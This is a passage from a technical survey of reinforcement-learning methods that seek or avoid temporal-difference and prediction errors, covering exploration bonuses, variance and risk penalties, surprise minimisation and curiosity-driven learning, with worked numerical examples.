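This behaviour may be useful for QXplore because it gives $Q$ examples from both sides of the boundary. An agent with only one policy would have to give up reward to get them, which may be why the single-policy version settled at a lower level. Simmons-Edler and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with example trajectories but do not report how often it occurred.

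### Three sources of instability

QXplore chose continuous actions by searching over candidates. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues used ordinary policy networks instead, they struggled to keep the reward-seeking policy from settling on poor solutions. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2025) traces such failures to three causes and proposes a remedy for each. Like QXplore, its method, Stable Error-seeking Exploration (SEE), trains one policy for return and another for absolute TD error.

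One cause is distance between the policies. Off-policy methods can in principle learn from any experience, but deep networks do so badly when the data come from a policy very unlike the one they are evaluating. SEE therefore combines the two policies while it collects data. At each step both propose an action, $a_Q$ for return and $a_\Delta$ for error, and each proposal gets a score from its own critic:

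$$A(a_Q) = Q(s,a_Q) - Q(s,a_\Delta), \qquad A(a_\Delta) = \Delta(s,a_\Delta) - \Delta(s,a_Q)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the critic for the exploration objective. The agent halves both actions' scores and picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its halved score. If $a_Q$ is better by 2 for return and $a_\Delta$ is better by 1 for error, the agent takes $a_Q$ about 62% of the time. When each policy's action is only slightly better on its own objective, the choice is close to even, so the data include behavior between the two policies.

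Griesbach and D'Eramo argue that the scores need no further balancing because both depend on the same task reward. But the absolute size of the scores still matters. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the task, but in this example it would raise the probability of $a_Q$ from 62% to over 99%.

Another cause is that the agent avoids ending episodes. Unsigned errors are never negative, so an agent that adds them up can gain but never lose by continuing. In the corridor with estimates of 3 and 6, suppose the agent can stand still in $s_1$. Each step of standing still gives an error of size $|0.9 \times 6 - 6| = 0.6$, for a discounted total of 6 if the agent stays forever. Leaving through the exit gives a single error of 4. With a frozen critic, the agent therefore stays in $s_1$ and never collects the experience that would correct its largest error.

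SEE removes this incentive by seeking the largest discounted error on the path instead of the sum:

$$\Delta(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big(|\delta|,\; \gamma \max_{a'} \Delta(s',a')\big)$$

Leaving $s_1$ immediately now scores 4, waiting one step before leaving scores 3.6, and never leaving scores 0.6. Griesbach and D'Eramo would have preferred to maximise the average error per step, but they saw no clear way to estimate it from experience generated by other policies.

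The remaining cause is the moving target. As the reward-seeking critic learns, its errors change, so the exploration critic's rewards change for reasons not reflected in its inputs. SEE adds this information through a technique called fingerprinting. The agent passes 16 probe inputs, each a state and an action, through the reward-seeking critic and gives the 16 resulting values to the exploration critic as an additional input. Training adjusts the probes to make them as informative as possible.

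Gershman also makes the general point that a reward that depends on the agent becomes an ordinary reward if the designer treats the relevant part of the agent as part of the environment's state. SEE applies this idea only partly, because its update uses the same fingerprint for the next state as for the current one. The exploration policy is therefore trained as though the critic will not change, so training gives it no incentive to prevent the critic from learning.

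Griesbach and D'Eramo added SEE to two standard algorithms for continuous actions: soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards its policy for keeping its actions varied, and TD3, which normally adds fixed noise to its actions. They tested eight environments, including a pendulum, several simulated walking bodies, a large maze and a robot arm that has to pick up and place a block. Each environment had a version with dense rewards that reflected every step towards the goal, one with sparse rewards only at the goal, and one with sparse rewards and a penalty for every action. In the third version, doing nothing was always a local optimum. They ran every combination 20 times, using the base algorithms' settings without further tuning.

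SEE made little difference with dense rewards, helped somewhat with sparse ones and helped most when actions were penalized. In the pendulum task with penalized actions, no run of plain SAC reached the goal. In the sparse-reward pick-and-place task, the block sometimes started at its target, so all methods received some reward, but only SAC with SEE learned from it. On the one-legged Hopper, SEE did not improve results even in the difficult versions.

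The ablations support the full method more than its individual remedies. With SAC, the full method performed best on average, although the maximum update made the pendulum task harder. With TD3, the maximum update lowered performance under sparse rewards. Mixing the two policies helped most. Griesbach and D'Eramo had removed TD3's usual action noise and suggest that some random exploration remains useful even when another policy directs exploration.

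These experiments compare SEE only with its base algorithms, so they do not show whether it explores better than QXplore or RND. Random actions could occasionally find the goal in every environment, so the hardest sparse-reward problems remain untested. SEE also roughly doubles the computation. Like QXplore, it has no protection against random rewards, and its exploring policy could keep pulling the lever that gives a reward of 0 or 20. This is a reward-based version of the noisy-television problem, in which an agent that seeks novelty gets stuck watching a screen of random images.

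### Using signed errors only to choose exploratory actions

An agent can also use its errors to guide exploration without trying to maximise them. *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, by Parker and Sheppard (2025), describes Positive Error Bias, a small change to the common practice of taking a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the best-rated action otherwise. The agent stores the latest signed TD error for every action in every state, $Z(s,a) \leftarrow \delta$. When it explores, it draws an action with probability

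$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{Z(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Z(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the bias. If three actions last produced errors of 2, 0 and −2, a temperature of 10 gives them probabilities of about 40%, 33% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.4, the action with the error of 2 gets over 99%.

The agent's reward never includes the errors, so no policy learns to plan for them. An agent would not stay near a reward threshold to collect errors, but it also would not travel to a distant region where it expects the critic to be wrong. $Z$ stores a single recent error, which affects only the next exploratory choice.

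Parker and Sheppard first tested the method on a choice between ten options. The best had an average reward of 10, and the others averaged between 0 and 5. After 1,000 steps, agents with the bias had an average reward of 7.2, compared with 6.5 for agents that explored at random. The difference was statistically significant by the seventh step.

The experiments also used two small grid worlds with a wall down the middle. A nearby exit gave a reward of 7 or 9, depending on grid size, an exit on the other side of the wall gave twice as much, and every step gave a reward of −1. On a scale where the far exit counts as 4 and the near one as 2, agents with the bias averaged above 3.8 at the end of training, while the average for random exploration was negative.

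Positive surprises may explain only part of this result, because step costs also turn the agent's bias toward higher errors into a preference for untried moves. All estimates and stored errors started at zero, so the first attempt at an ordinary move produced an error of −1, while untried moves kept a stored error of 0. At the temperature of 0.4 that Parker and Sheppard used here, an exploring agent would be about 12 times as likely to pick an untried move as an ordinary move it had tried once.

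With neural networks, the results depended on how hard exploration was. On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents that explored at random learned almost nothing in 400 episodes, while the biased agents began to improve after about 200. On CartPole, which requires balancing a pole, the biased agents were doing better within 25 episodes. On Acrobot, which requires swinging up a two-part pendulum, the two kinds of agent did not differ significantly, perhaps because almost any exploratory action was good enough.

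The method does not distinguish value errors that reflect learning from those caused by chance. At a low temperature, the next exploratory action tends to go to whichever noisy option most recently gave a lucky reward, and Parker and Sheppard warn that exploration may get stuck there. They tuned the temperature for each type of task and compared the method only with random exploration.

### Separating ignorance from chance

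A single TD error cannot show whether the critic still has something to learn or the outcome was random. Several critics together can give a better indication. In *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020) train a group of $K$ value functions on different samples of the same experience. They calculate every member's TD error on one observed step and use the standard deviation of these errors as the intrinsic reward:

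$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\delta_k - \bar\delta)^2}$$

All members use the same reward and the same next state, so randomness in the reward shifts every error equally and does not affect their spread. Suppose the last step of a corridor gives a reward of 0 or 20, and three members estimate the value of that step as 9, 10 and 11. If the reward is 20, their errors are 11, 10 and 9. If it is 0, the errors are −9, −10 and −11. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases and falls to zero if the members come to agree, whereas QXplore's bonus would stay at about 10.

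The designers measure disagreement about TD errors rather than values because, they argue, TD errors suffer less from mistakes that are similar in neighbouring states. If the average value estimate is too high by $b$ in both a state and the next one, the average TD error is off by $(\gamma - 1)b$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, overestimating both values by 10 changes the average TD error by $-0.1$. In their experiments, versions that used the spread of the values explored less well.

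However, if the members all make the same mistake, the spread is zero and the agent has no incentive to return. Flennerhag and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a different fixed random function to each member, so that their estimates differ where data are scarce. Training noise can also leave a little disagreement after there is nothing useful left to learn.

A second group of value functions learns from the task reward plus $\beta\sigma$. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one member of either group to follow. The groups have to be separate because adding $\sigma$ to the original group's reward could start a feedback loop in which uncertainty and reward raise each other.

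One test was Deep Sea, an $N$ by $N$ grid in which only one of $2^N$ policies finds a positive reward. This method was the only one tested that was nearly optimal on both the ordinary version and one with random failures. Flennerhag and colleagues could not make QXplore perform well on Deep Sea. This is weak evidence against QXplore, because they used a standard set-up that was not designed for it. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues had themselves expected TD errors to have no advantage over novelty on long chains of states without reward.

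On seven hard-to-explore Atari games, the method improved the average score relative to human players by 30% over the baselines after 20 billion training steps. It scored 5,233 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about half of RND's published 10,070, and zero on Pitfall. Both games have extremely sparse rewards. The value functions' estimates may differ little before the agent finds any reward, whereas a novelty bonus still leads the agent into new rooms.

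### Errors with a known answer

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid irreducible error by giving the agent additional prediction problems whose answers are already known. They start with a fixed random network $f$ and treat its output as the correct action values of an imaginary task. Working backwards, they find the reward that would make this true:

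$$R = f(s,a) - \gamma f(s',a')$$

The discounted sum of these rewards along a path telescopes to $f(s,a)$. In the two-state corridor, let $f$ be 2 at $s_0$ and 5 at $s_1$. The rewards are $2 - 0.9 \times 5 = -2.5$ for the first step and 5 for the last, and their discounted sum is $-2.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 2$, which is $f$ at $s_0$.

A second network, $\hat f$, learns these values by TD learning. Because the designers know the answer, they can measure how wrong $\hat f$ is directly, without using the TD error as a stand-in. With several such pairs of networks, the bonus for an action is the largest gap:

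$$b(s,a) = \max_i \big|\hat f_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)\big|$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + c\,b(s,a)$, where $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Randomness in the environment leaves no permanent error. If $s_0$ sometimes leads to a state where $f$ is 1 instead of 5, the reward for that step becomes $2 - 0.9 \times 1 = 1.1$, and once $\hat f$ is correct the learning target is still $1.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2$. Random task rewards have no direct effect because the bonus does not use them.

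Another advantage is that actions the agent has never tried start with a large bonus, because $\hat f$ and $f$ start as unrelated random networks. Training reduces the gap between them only where the agent has gathered experience. QXplore, by contrast, has to experience an error before it can learn to seek it, except where its networks happen to generalise.

In a version of Deep Sea without reward, agents with these bonuses visited all 1,275 reachable cells of a 50 by 50 grid within 10,000 episodes, even when they used only one random function. RND left much of the grid unexplored, as did a version that trained $\hat f$ to copy $f$ directly, without TD learning. Direct copying removes the gap between $\hat f$ and $f$ at a familiar action, even if that action leads to unfamiliar states. With TD learning, errors in those later states can keep the bonus high.

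The method also learned fastest and reached the best final performance on four small exploration tasks with rewards. It mostly matched RND on six Atari games, with three runs each. Wahab and colleagues observed that the bonuses always shrank to zero in their experiments, but no existing theory guarantees this when the agent's policy keeps changing.

Ensemble bonuses ignore task rewards, so only $Q$ guides the agent towards them. QXplore preferred the direction in which it had found reward because its bonus depends on task rewards, but this dependence also makes it vulnerable to random rewards.

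DEVOTE, a related system, shows that removing irreducible error does not solve the moving-target problem. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) pairs fixed random functions with a network that learns to cancel them wherever the agent has been. The uncancelled remainder marks unfamiliar places, and another network estimates how much of it the agent can reach in future. Summing the absolute values of these remainders gave a stronger and more stable signal than summing their signed values.

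As the agent explored, the signal kept moving to new places, and the networks gradually lost their ability to track it. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, a growing share of their neurons became inactive until the agent stopped reaching new areas. Diaz-Bone and colleagues fixed this by periodically blending the weights of the exploration networks with fresh random ones. They did not reset the critic for the task reward. With resets, DEVOTE covered more of a spiral maze than RND and three other methods. The resets helped most in that maze, where the unexplored region keeps shifting, and less for a simulated runner, where obtaining a useful signal was the harder problem.

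## Avoiding value errors: predictability and risk

An agent that seeks large prediction errors keeps pulling a lever that gives a reward of either 0 or 20. If the designer subtracts the error instead of adding it, the agent prefers more predictable rewards, which makes sense when a bad outcome could be a helicopter crash. The error then serves as a measure of risk, but an imperfect one, because it increases with both randomness in the world and inaccuracy in the critic's value estimates.

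### Controllability

Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, call a state controllable if the agent can easily predict the effects of its actions there. They define the controllability of an action as its average unsigned TD error with a minus sign:

$$C^\pi(s,a) = -\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,|\delta_t| \;\big|\; s_t = s, a_t = a\,\big]$$

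The highest possible value is zero, for an action whose consequences the critic predicts perfectly. The agent learns $C$ alongside its action values, from errors it computes anyway:

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta| + C(s,a)\big)$$

If $C$ is −2, the new error has size 6, and $\alpha'$ is 0.1, then $C$ falls to −2.4. The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \omega\,C(s,a)$, where a larger $\omega$ makes the agent more cautious. The updates of $Q$ don't include the penalty, so a designer can remove it later and still have usable value estimates.

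Gershman lists this among the methods that draw agents towards error, but $C$ is never positive, so adding $C$ pushes them away from it. Gehring and Precup do mention that a designer who tolerates risk could reverse the sign.

Their first test was an 18 by 18 grid with a goal and several slippery patches. Leaving an ordinary square gives a reward of −1. Leaving a slippery one gives a random reward between −12 and 10, which also averages −1, so an agent that maximizes only expected return gains nothing by avoiding slippery squares. But the random reward alone produces an average unsigned error of 5.5.

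This penalty deters the agent from entering a slippery patch only indirectly, through noise in the critic. The random reward arrives on leaving a slippery square, so all the actions available there are about equally uncontrollable, while stepping onto the square gives a certain −1. Since $C$ covers only one step, an exact and steady critic would give the agent almost no warning at the edge of a patch. With a step size of 0.1, however, the random rewards keep the estimate for a slippery square fluctuating by a little over 1 on average, which produces an error when the agent steps in. If crossing the patch saves two steps, $\omega$ must be nearly 2 before the agent takes the detour. A penalty that added up errors along the route would grow by 5.5 for every slippery square.

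Over 10,000 runs, agents with the penalty still learned faster than plain Sarsa, and their returns varied less. Intermediate values of $\omega$ gave the most stable value estimates.

In the second test, the agent could not tell most states apart. It chose between two equally long paths, one of which contained a state with a unique observation. For this test, Gehring and Precup let $C$ include discounted errors from later steps. Agents with a moderate penalty settled on the path with the unique observation sooner, but a very large penalty slowed learning because the agents explored too little.

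The third test was a simulated helicopter that had to hover in random winds. Agents with either of two penalties did significantly better than agents without one. With $\omega = 50$, agents improved dramatically early on but became too cautious and ended with a sub-optimal policy. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering $\omega$ over time. They attribute the early gains to the task, in which one bad action can cause a crash and an agent that passes up a risky action can usually return to the same situation later. They had tuned the learning rate for the agent without a penalty, so the comparison did not favour their method.

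### When squared errors measure variance

With squared errors and an exact critic, the penalty has a precise meaning. The discounted sum of TD errors telescopes to the return minus the starting estimate, so if $\hat V = V^\pi$,

$$G_0 - V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t$$

Squaring both sides gives the squares of the individual errors plus products of errors from different steps:

$$\big(G_0 - V^\pi(s_0)\big)^2 = \sum_{t}\gamma^{2t}\delta_t^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\gamma^{i+j}\delta_i\delta_j$$

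The average of the left side is the variance of the return. On the right, an exact critic's next error averages zero whatever has happened before, so the products average zero too. This leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{2t}\delta_t^2\Big]$$

In the corridor where the last step gives a reward of 0 or 20, the first error is 0 and the second is ±10. The formula gives $0.81 \times 100 = 81$. The return from $s_0$ is either 0 or 18, so its variance is also 81.

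*Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett et al., 2018) proves a more general version, which lets an agent learn the variance with a second, ordinary TD learner whose reward is $\delta^2$ and whose discount factor is $\gamma^2$.

With a wrong critic, the sum can be too large or too small. The original corridor contains no randomness, so its return has zero variance, but estimates of 3 and 6 produce errors of 2.4 and 4, and the formula gives a variance of 18.7. Underestimating the variance is more dangerous. Suppose a first step without reward leads, with equal probability, to a state that gives a reward of 1 or −1 on every later step, forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 9 or −9, with a variance of 81. A critic that values every state at 0 has no error on the first step and an error of size 1 on every later step, and the discounted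 squared errors add up to only 4.3. The sum is too small because the errors on each path all have the same sign, so their products no longer cancel.

Sherstan and colleagues derived a bound on the discrepancy that grows with the critic's error. They also tested the method in a small environment with critics fixed at wrong values. It tended to overestimate the variance, but it had a smaller overall error than an older method, which estimates the average squared return and subtracts the squared value.

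### Penalising variance in practice

Gehring and Precup's idea soon spread to agents that choose between options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps until a learned rule ends them. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,o_0) - \psi\,\delta^2(s_0,o_0,a_0)\big]$$

where $o_0$ is the first option and $\psi$ is the weight of the penalty. This penalises only the first error, whereas the variance identity needs all of them. In their main test, a grid of four rooms with some squares paying random rewards between −15 and 15, the agent started from a random square each time, so the penalty could reach the whole grid. The agents learned to avoid the random squares, and their returns varied less.

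On three Atari games, the average scores over 100 games after training were as follows.

| $\psi$ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

On each game, the best penalty setting scored higher than no penalty, but the gain on Qbert is small enough to be due to chance, and no single setting helped on all three games. A slightly larger penalty ruined performance on Qbert. Jain and colleagues suggest starting with $\psi = 0$ so that the agent can explore freely, then raising it gradually, which is the reverse of what Gehring and Precup proposed.

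Later work penalises the variance of the whole return. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) trains a second critic to estimate this variance, again with a discount factor of $\gamma^2$, and leaves the effect of a biased value function to future work. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019) instead penalises the variance of individual rewards, which is easier to optimise but differs from the variance of the return. In the original corridor, the rewards of 0 and 10 have a positive variance even though the return is certain.

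Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, dispense with the second critic. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

but in place of the true variance, their more successful version uses the amount by which each action value has fluctuated around its running average during training. They tested it in a grid with a central region of random rewards that average the same as the rewards elsewhere. With $\beta = 0.1$, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average return stayed similar. In terms of standard deviation, that is a reduction of about 59%.

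They also built a simulator of superconducting wire production from 58,240 factory measurements. The agent adjusted a heater to maximise the current the wire could carry. With $\beta = 0.01$, the standard deviation of the return fell by 63% and the average of the worst tenth of returns improved, but average current fell by 6.3%. With $\beta = 1$, the agent chose nearly constant actions, and its returns varied more than at $\beta = 0.01$. They had made the simulated noise larger near the heater's limits and after abrupt adjustments, so the agent had a clear pattern to learn.

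Estimates also fluctuate as the agent learns, so this signal can penalise actions only because the agent has revised their values a lot. Panda and colleagues prove that training converges as long as the signal is bounded, even if it does not match the true variance. They acknowledge that the resulting policy may then differ from one trained with a penalty on the true variance.

### Giving bad surprises more weight

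Even an exact variance penalty can produce absurd choices. The lever that gives a reward of 0 or 20 has an average of 10 and a variance of 100. With $\beta = 0.2$, it scores $10 - 20 = -10$, so the agent prefers a certain 0, although the lever never gives less than that. This happens because the variance penalty counts rewards above the average as well as those below it.

Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed an alternative in 2002. Their agent learns from a transformed TD error, which gives positive and negative surprises different weights:

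$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \alpha \times \begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0\\ (1+\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1, and positive values make the agent cautious. The estimate for the lever settles where the weighted surprises balance:

$$(1-\kappa)(20 - \hat V) = (1+\kappa)\,\hat V \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat V = 10(1-\kappa)$$

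At $\kappa = 0.5$, the lever's value is 5. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, this value falls toward 0, the worst outcome, but never below it.

The transformed error equals $\delta - \kappa|\delta|$, which resembles other penalties on unsigned error, but one difference is that the weight $\kappa$ must be below 1. A positive error therefore always raises the estimate, even if only slightly. In the original corridor, the estimates still converge on 9 and 10, and caution only slows their rise. If $\kappa$ were 4, the weight that kept the agent standing in $s_0$, the error of 4 on the last step would become −12. The critic would lower an estimate that was already too low, the next error would be larger, and the estimate would keep falling.

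The method with $\kappa$ also combines value and risk in a single estimate, so an agent that has learned with one $\kappa$ must relearn the estimate to use another. Gehring and Precup's agent estimates the two separately and can change $\omega$ at any time.

Shen and colleagues generalised the idea in *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (2014) by passing the TD error through a utility function. They show that this in effect changes both the rewards and the probabilities. At $\kappa = 0.5$, for example, the agent values the lever as if the chance of getting 20 were one in four. With suitable utility functions, the agents reproduce features of human choice, such as different attitudes to risk for gains and losses.

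Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, reweight whole returns instead of single errors. Their agents learn from fixed datasets in which the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The critic predicts a probability for each possible return, and the agent generates several candidate actions and compares them by a score that gives low returns extra weight:

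$$(k+1)\int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,(1-u)^k\,du$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return that the agent falls short of with probability $u$, and $k$ sets how cautious the agent is. When $k$ is a whole number, the score is the expected lowest return from $k+1$ independent tries. At $k = 1$, the lever again scores 5, because both tries return 20 only a quarter of the time.

Kang and Kwon raise the concern that an action with consistently low returns also has low variance. Their score handles this case because a guaranteed return of 1 scores only 1. The method beat the alternatives on more than 40 simulated control tasks, with the largest gains on long tasks and inconsistent data. In practice, the agent uses an approximation of the score, which picked the same action as the exact score in 96.9% of states.

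### The dark-room problem

The objectives of all these agents still include return. An agent that only minimises its value errors has no incentive to leave a state with low return. For example, a cell that gives a reward of −1 on every step has a value of exactly −10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and once the critic has learned this, the agent can stay there forever without another error.

The free-energy principle, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, faces a similar objection. It holds that living things act to keep their observations unsurprising. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\log p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is its probability under the creature's model of the world. Critics reply that such a creature should find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

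Friston, Thornton and Clark answered in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal that expects to be fed and warm will find a dark room more and more surprising as it gets hungry. It will then leave, but only because its model describes what it needs as well as what usually happens to it. If the model gives being fed a probability of 0.99 and being hungry 0.01, the log probabilities are −0.01 and −4.6, which a designer could have used as rewards. The dark room remains a problem for a creature that learns its expectations from experience, since it would get used to the dark.

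Another answer is that creatures also value information, and later versions of the theory include a term for it. This term gives an agent a reason to explore the room, but once the agent has learned everything it can there, the term gives it a reason to leave only if it expects to learn more outside.

A third answer is that the real world rarely offers such a room. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested this idea with agents that receive no task reward. At each step, the agent gets

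$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where $p_\theta$ is a model fitted to the states it has seen so far in the episode. Suppose the model counts visits to two rooms, starting with one imaginary visit to each. After eight visits to the first room, staying there earns $\log 0.9 = -0.11$ and moving to the other earns $\log 0.1 = -2.3$. If nothing disturbs either room, the agent stays where it began. Berseth and colleagues accept that in static environments their agents may find such trivial solutions.

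The reward depends on the agent's own expectations, and in this case the designers want the agent to influence them. They give the policy the model's parameters $\theta$ and the time as inputs, so the policy can learn that an unfamiliar state now may lead to many familiar ones later. In their example, a robot encounters many surprises while building a shelter, but conditions inside the shelter then stay constant.

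In Tetris, pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, and only skilful play keeps the board in a familiar state. Agents that sought familiar states learned to play almost perfectly, about as well as agents rewarded for staying alive. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, they learned to avoid fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to fall less often at a cliff edge, on a treadmill and on a pedestal. Agents that sought novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks in Tetris and made the humanoid jump off the cliff.

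Agents that minimise surprise still need to explore. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agents reached a safe room only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited states. The two incentives can coexist because the bonus is measured against everything the agent has ever seen, whereas surprise is measured only against the current episode.

Berseth and colleagues compared the variety of states under random, novelty-seeking and surprise-minimising policies to predict where their method would work. In Tetris, novelty-seeking added little variety to random play, while surprise-minimising removed a lot. In the Atari game Berzerk, the reverse was true. They expected their method to do poorly on most of the Atari games they examined, because those games lacked the pattern found in Tetris.

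When a task reward is available, the surprise term can supplement it. Adding the term sped up learning in one of the Doom scenarios and helped the humanoid learn to walk with fewer falls. Both tasks penalize events that are also unusual, such as falling or dying. The designer's choice of observations also matters, because a danger missing from the observations cannot affect the surprise term.

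## Curiosity: errors in predicting what the agent will observe

An agent that avoids surprise stays in the room it knows. A curious agent has a reason to leave, because it earns more the worse it predicts what it observes next. The usual objective adds this error to the task reward:

$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + \beta\,\|\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\|^2$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, and $\hat o_{t+1}$ is the agent's prediction of it from the current observation and action. The prediction model trains on whatever the agent observes, so the curiosity bonus for a new observation usually shrinks each time that observation recurs. Errors in predicting observations do not depend on the task reward, so they can guide an agent that has never received any.

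### The noisy-television problem

Schmidhuber (2010) describes a 1990 system in which a recurrent neural network learned to predict the environment and the controller earned reward in proportion to the network's errors. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) changed the reward so that the controller seeks situations in which it expects to learn something, which are not always the situations it predicts worst.

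Suppose an agent can visit a room with a fixed picture, coded as 1, or flip a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1. Its predictions for both start at 0, and each visit or flip moves the corresponding prediction halfway to the average outcome. The best possible prediction for the coin is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on every flip, so the coin's average squared error never falls below 0.25. In the table, progress is how much a visit or flip reduces the average squared error.

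| Visit | Error in the room | Error on the coin | Progress in the room | Progress on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

An agent rewarded with its prediction error prefers the coin from the second visit on. At $\gamma = 0.9$, visiting the room forever is worth 1.3 and flipping the coin forever is worth 2.8. Measuring the error as surprise, $-\log p$, does not remove this preference, since each flip then earns $\log 2$, or 0.69, forever. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule that, with a perfect model, the expected reward is the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions. A television showing static is the standard example.

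Total progress is 1 in the room and 0.25 on the coin, which is the part of each error that learning can remove. Schmidhuber's 1991 system, an early version of this idea, used four networks and Q-learning to maximise the expected change in the estimated reliability of its predictions. In an artificial environment with random outcomes, it could do better than earlier systems, which trained their models by methods such as random search.

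Deep reinforcement learning nevertheless went back to rewarding raw prediction error. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) added a bonus for prediction error to deep Q-networks and tested it on 14 difficult Atari games, where the agents learned significantly faster than with random exploration. One agent learned to resurface at the right time because its model was bad at predicting the effects of resurfacing, which earned it a bonus. But when the scene changed dramatically, the model was wrong almost everywhere, so nearly every state earned the same bonus and the bonus no longer guided the agent's exploration.

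### The intrinsic curiosity module

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) knew of the proposal to reward learning progress but saw no computationally feasible way to measure it, so in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* they changed what the agent predicts instead. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never predict the pixels well, and the leaves don't affect it, so its predictions should leave them out.

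Their intrinsic curiosity module has three parts. An encoder $\phi$ turns each observation, a stack of four small greyscale frames, into 288 numbers called features. An inverse model receives the features of two consecutive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model receives the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The forward model's error is the reward:

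$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. The two models train together, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse loss and 0.2 on the forward loss. Moving leaves do not help to guess which way the agent turned, so the encoder has no reason to represent them. The inverse model also rules out a degenerate solution. An encoder that gave every image the same features would make the forward model's task trivial, but the inverse model could then not guess any actions.

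The main test used nine connected rooms in Doom, where the agent's only reward was 1 for finding a vest. Starting from a room 270 steps away, an actor-critic agent without curiosity never learned the task, while the same agent with the module and a version that predicted raw pixels both always succeeded. When the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise, the agent with the module still always succeeded, but the pixel version struggled. Starting 350 steps away, only the agent with the module ever succeeded, in 66% of runs. The researchers ran each method only three times.

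In *Super Mario Bros.*, agents trained without any game reward crossed over 30% of the first level. They learned to kill or dodge enemies because dying returned them to scenes they could already predict. They could not get past a pit at 38% of the level, as crossing it required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Agents that fell in never saw what lay beyond the pit, so they got no reward from prediction errors there.

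Curiosity can also damage a policy it has trained. When the agent trained on level 1 played level 3 without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After more training on level 3 with curiosity as the only reward, it covered 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a certain point and had already learned everything before it, so it received almost no reward, and its policy degenerated as updates continued.

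Pathak and colleagues want the module's encoder to represent things that can affect the agent even if it does not control them, such as another driver's car. But inferring the agent's action rarely requires this information, so the encoder may discard it. The module also does not protect against noise that the agent's actions can trigger.

### Fifty-four environments without a task

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also removed the end-of-episode signal, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, dying is just a transition back to the start of the game, and the agent avoids dying only because the start is predictable.

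Curious agents collected more game reward than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse-model features, and in 70% when they used a fixed random encoder. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere. The random encoder probably did so well because its features never change, so the forward model has a fixed target, whereas learned features keep changing as the encoder trains. However, the learned features seemed to transfer better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

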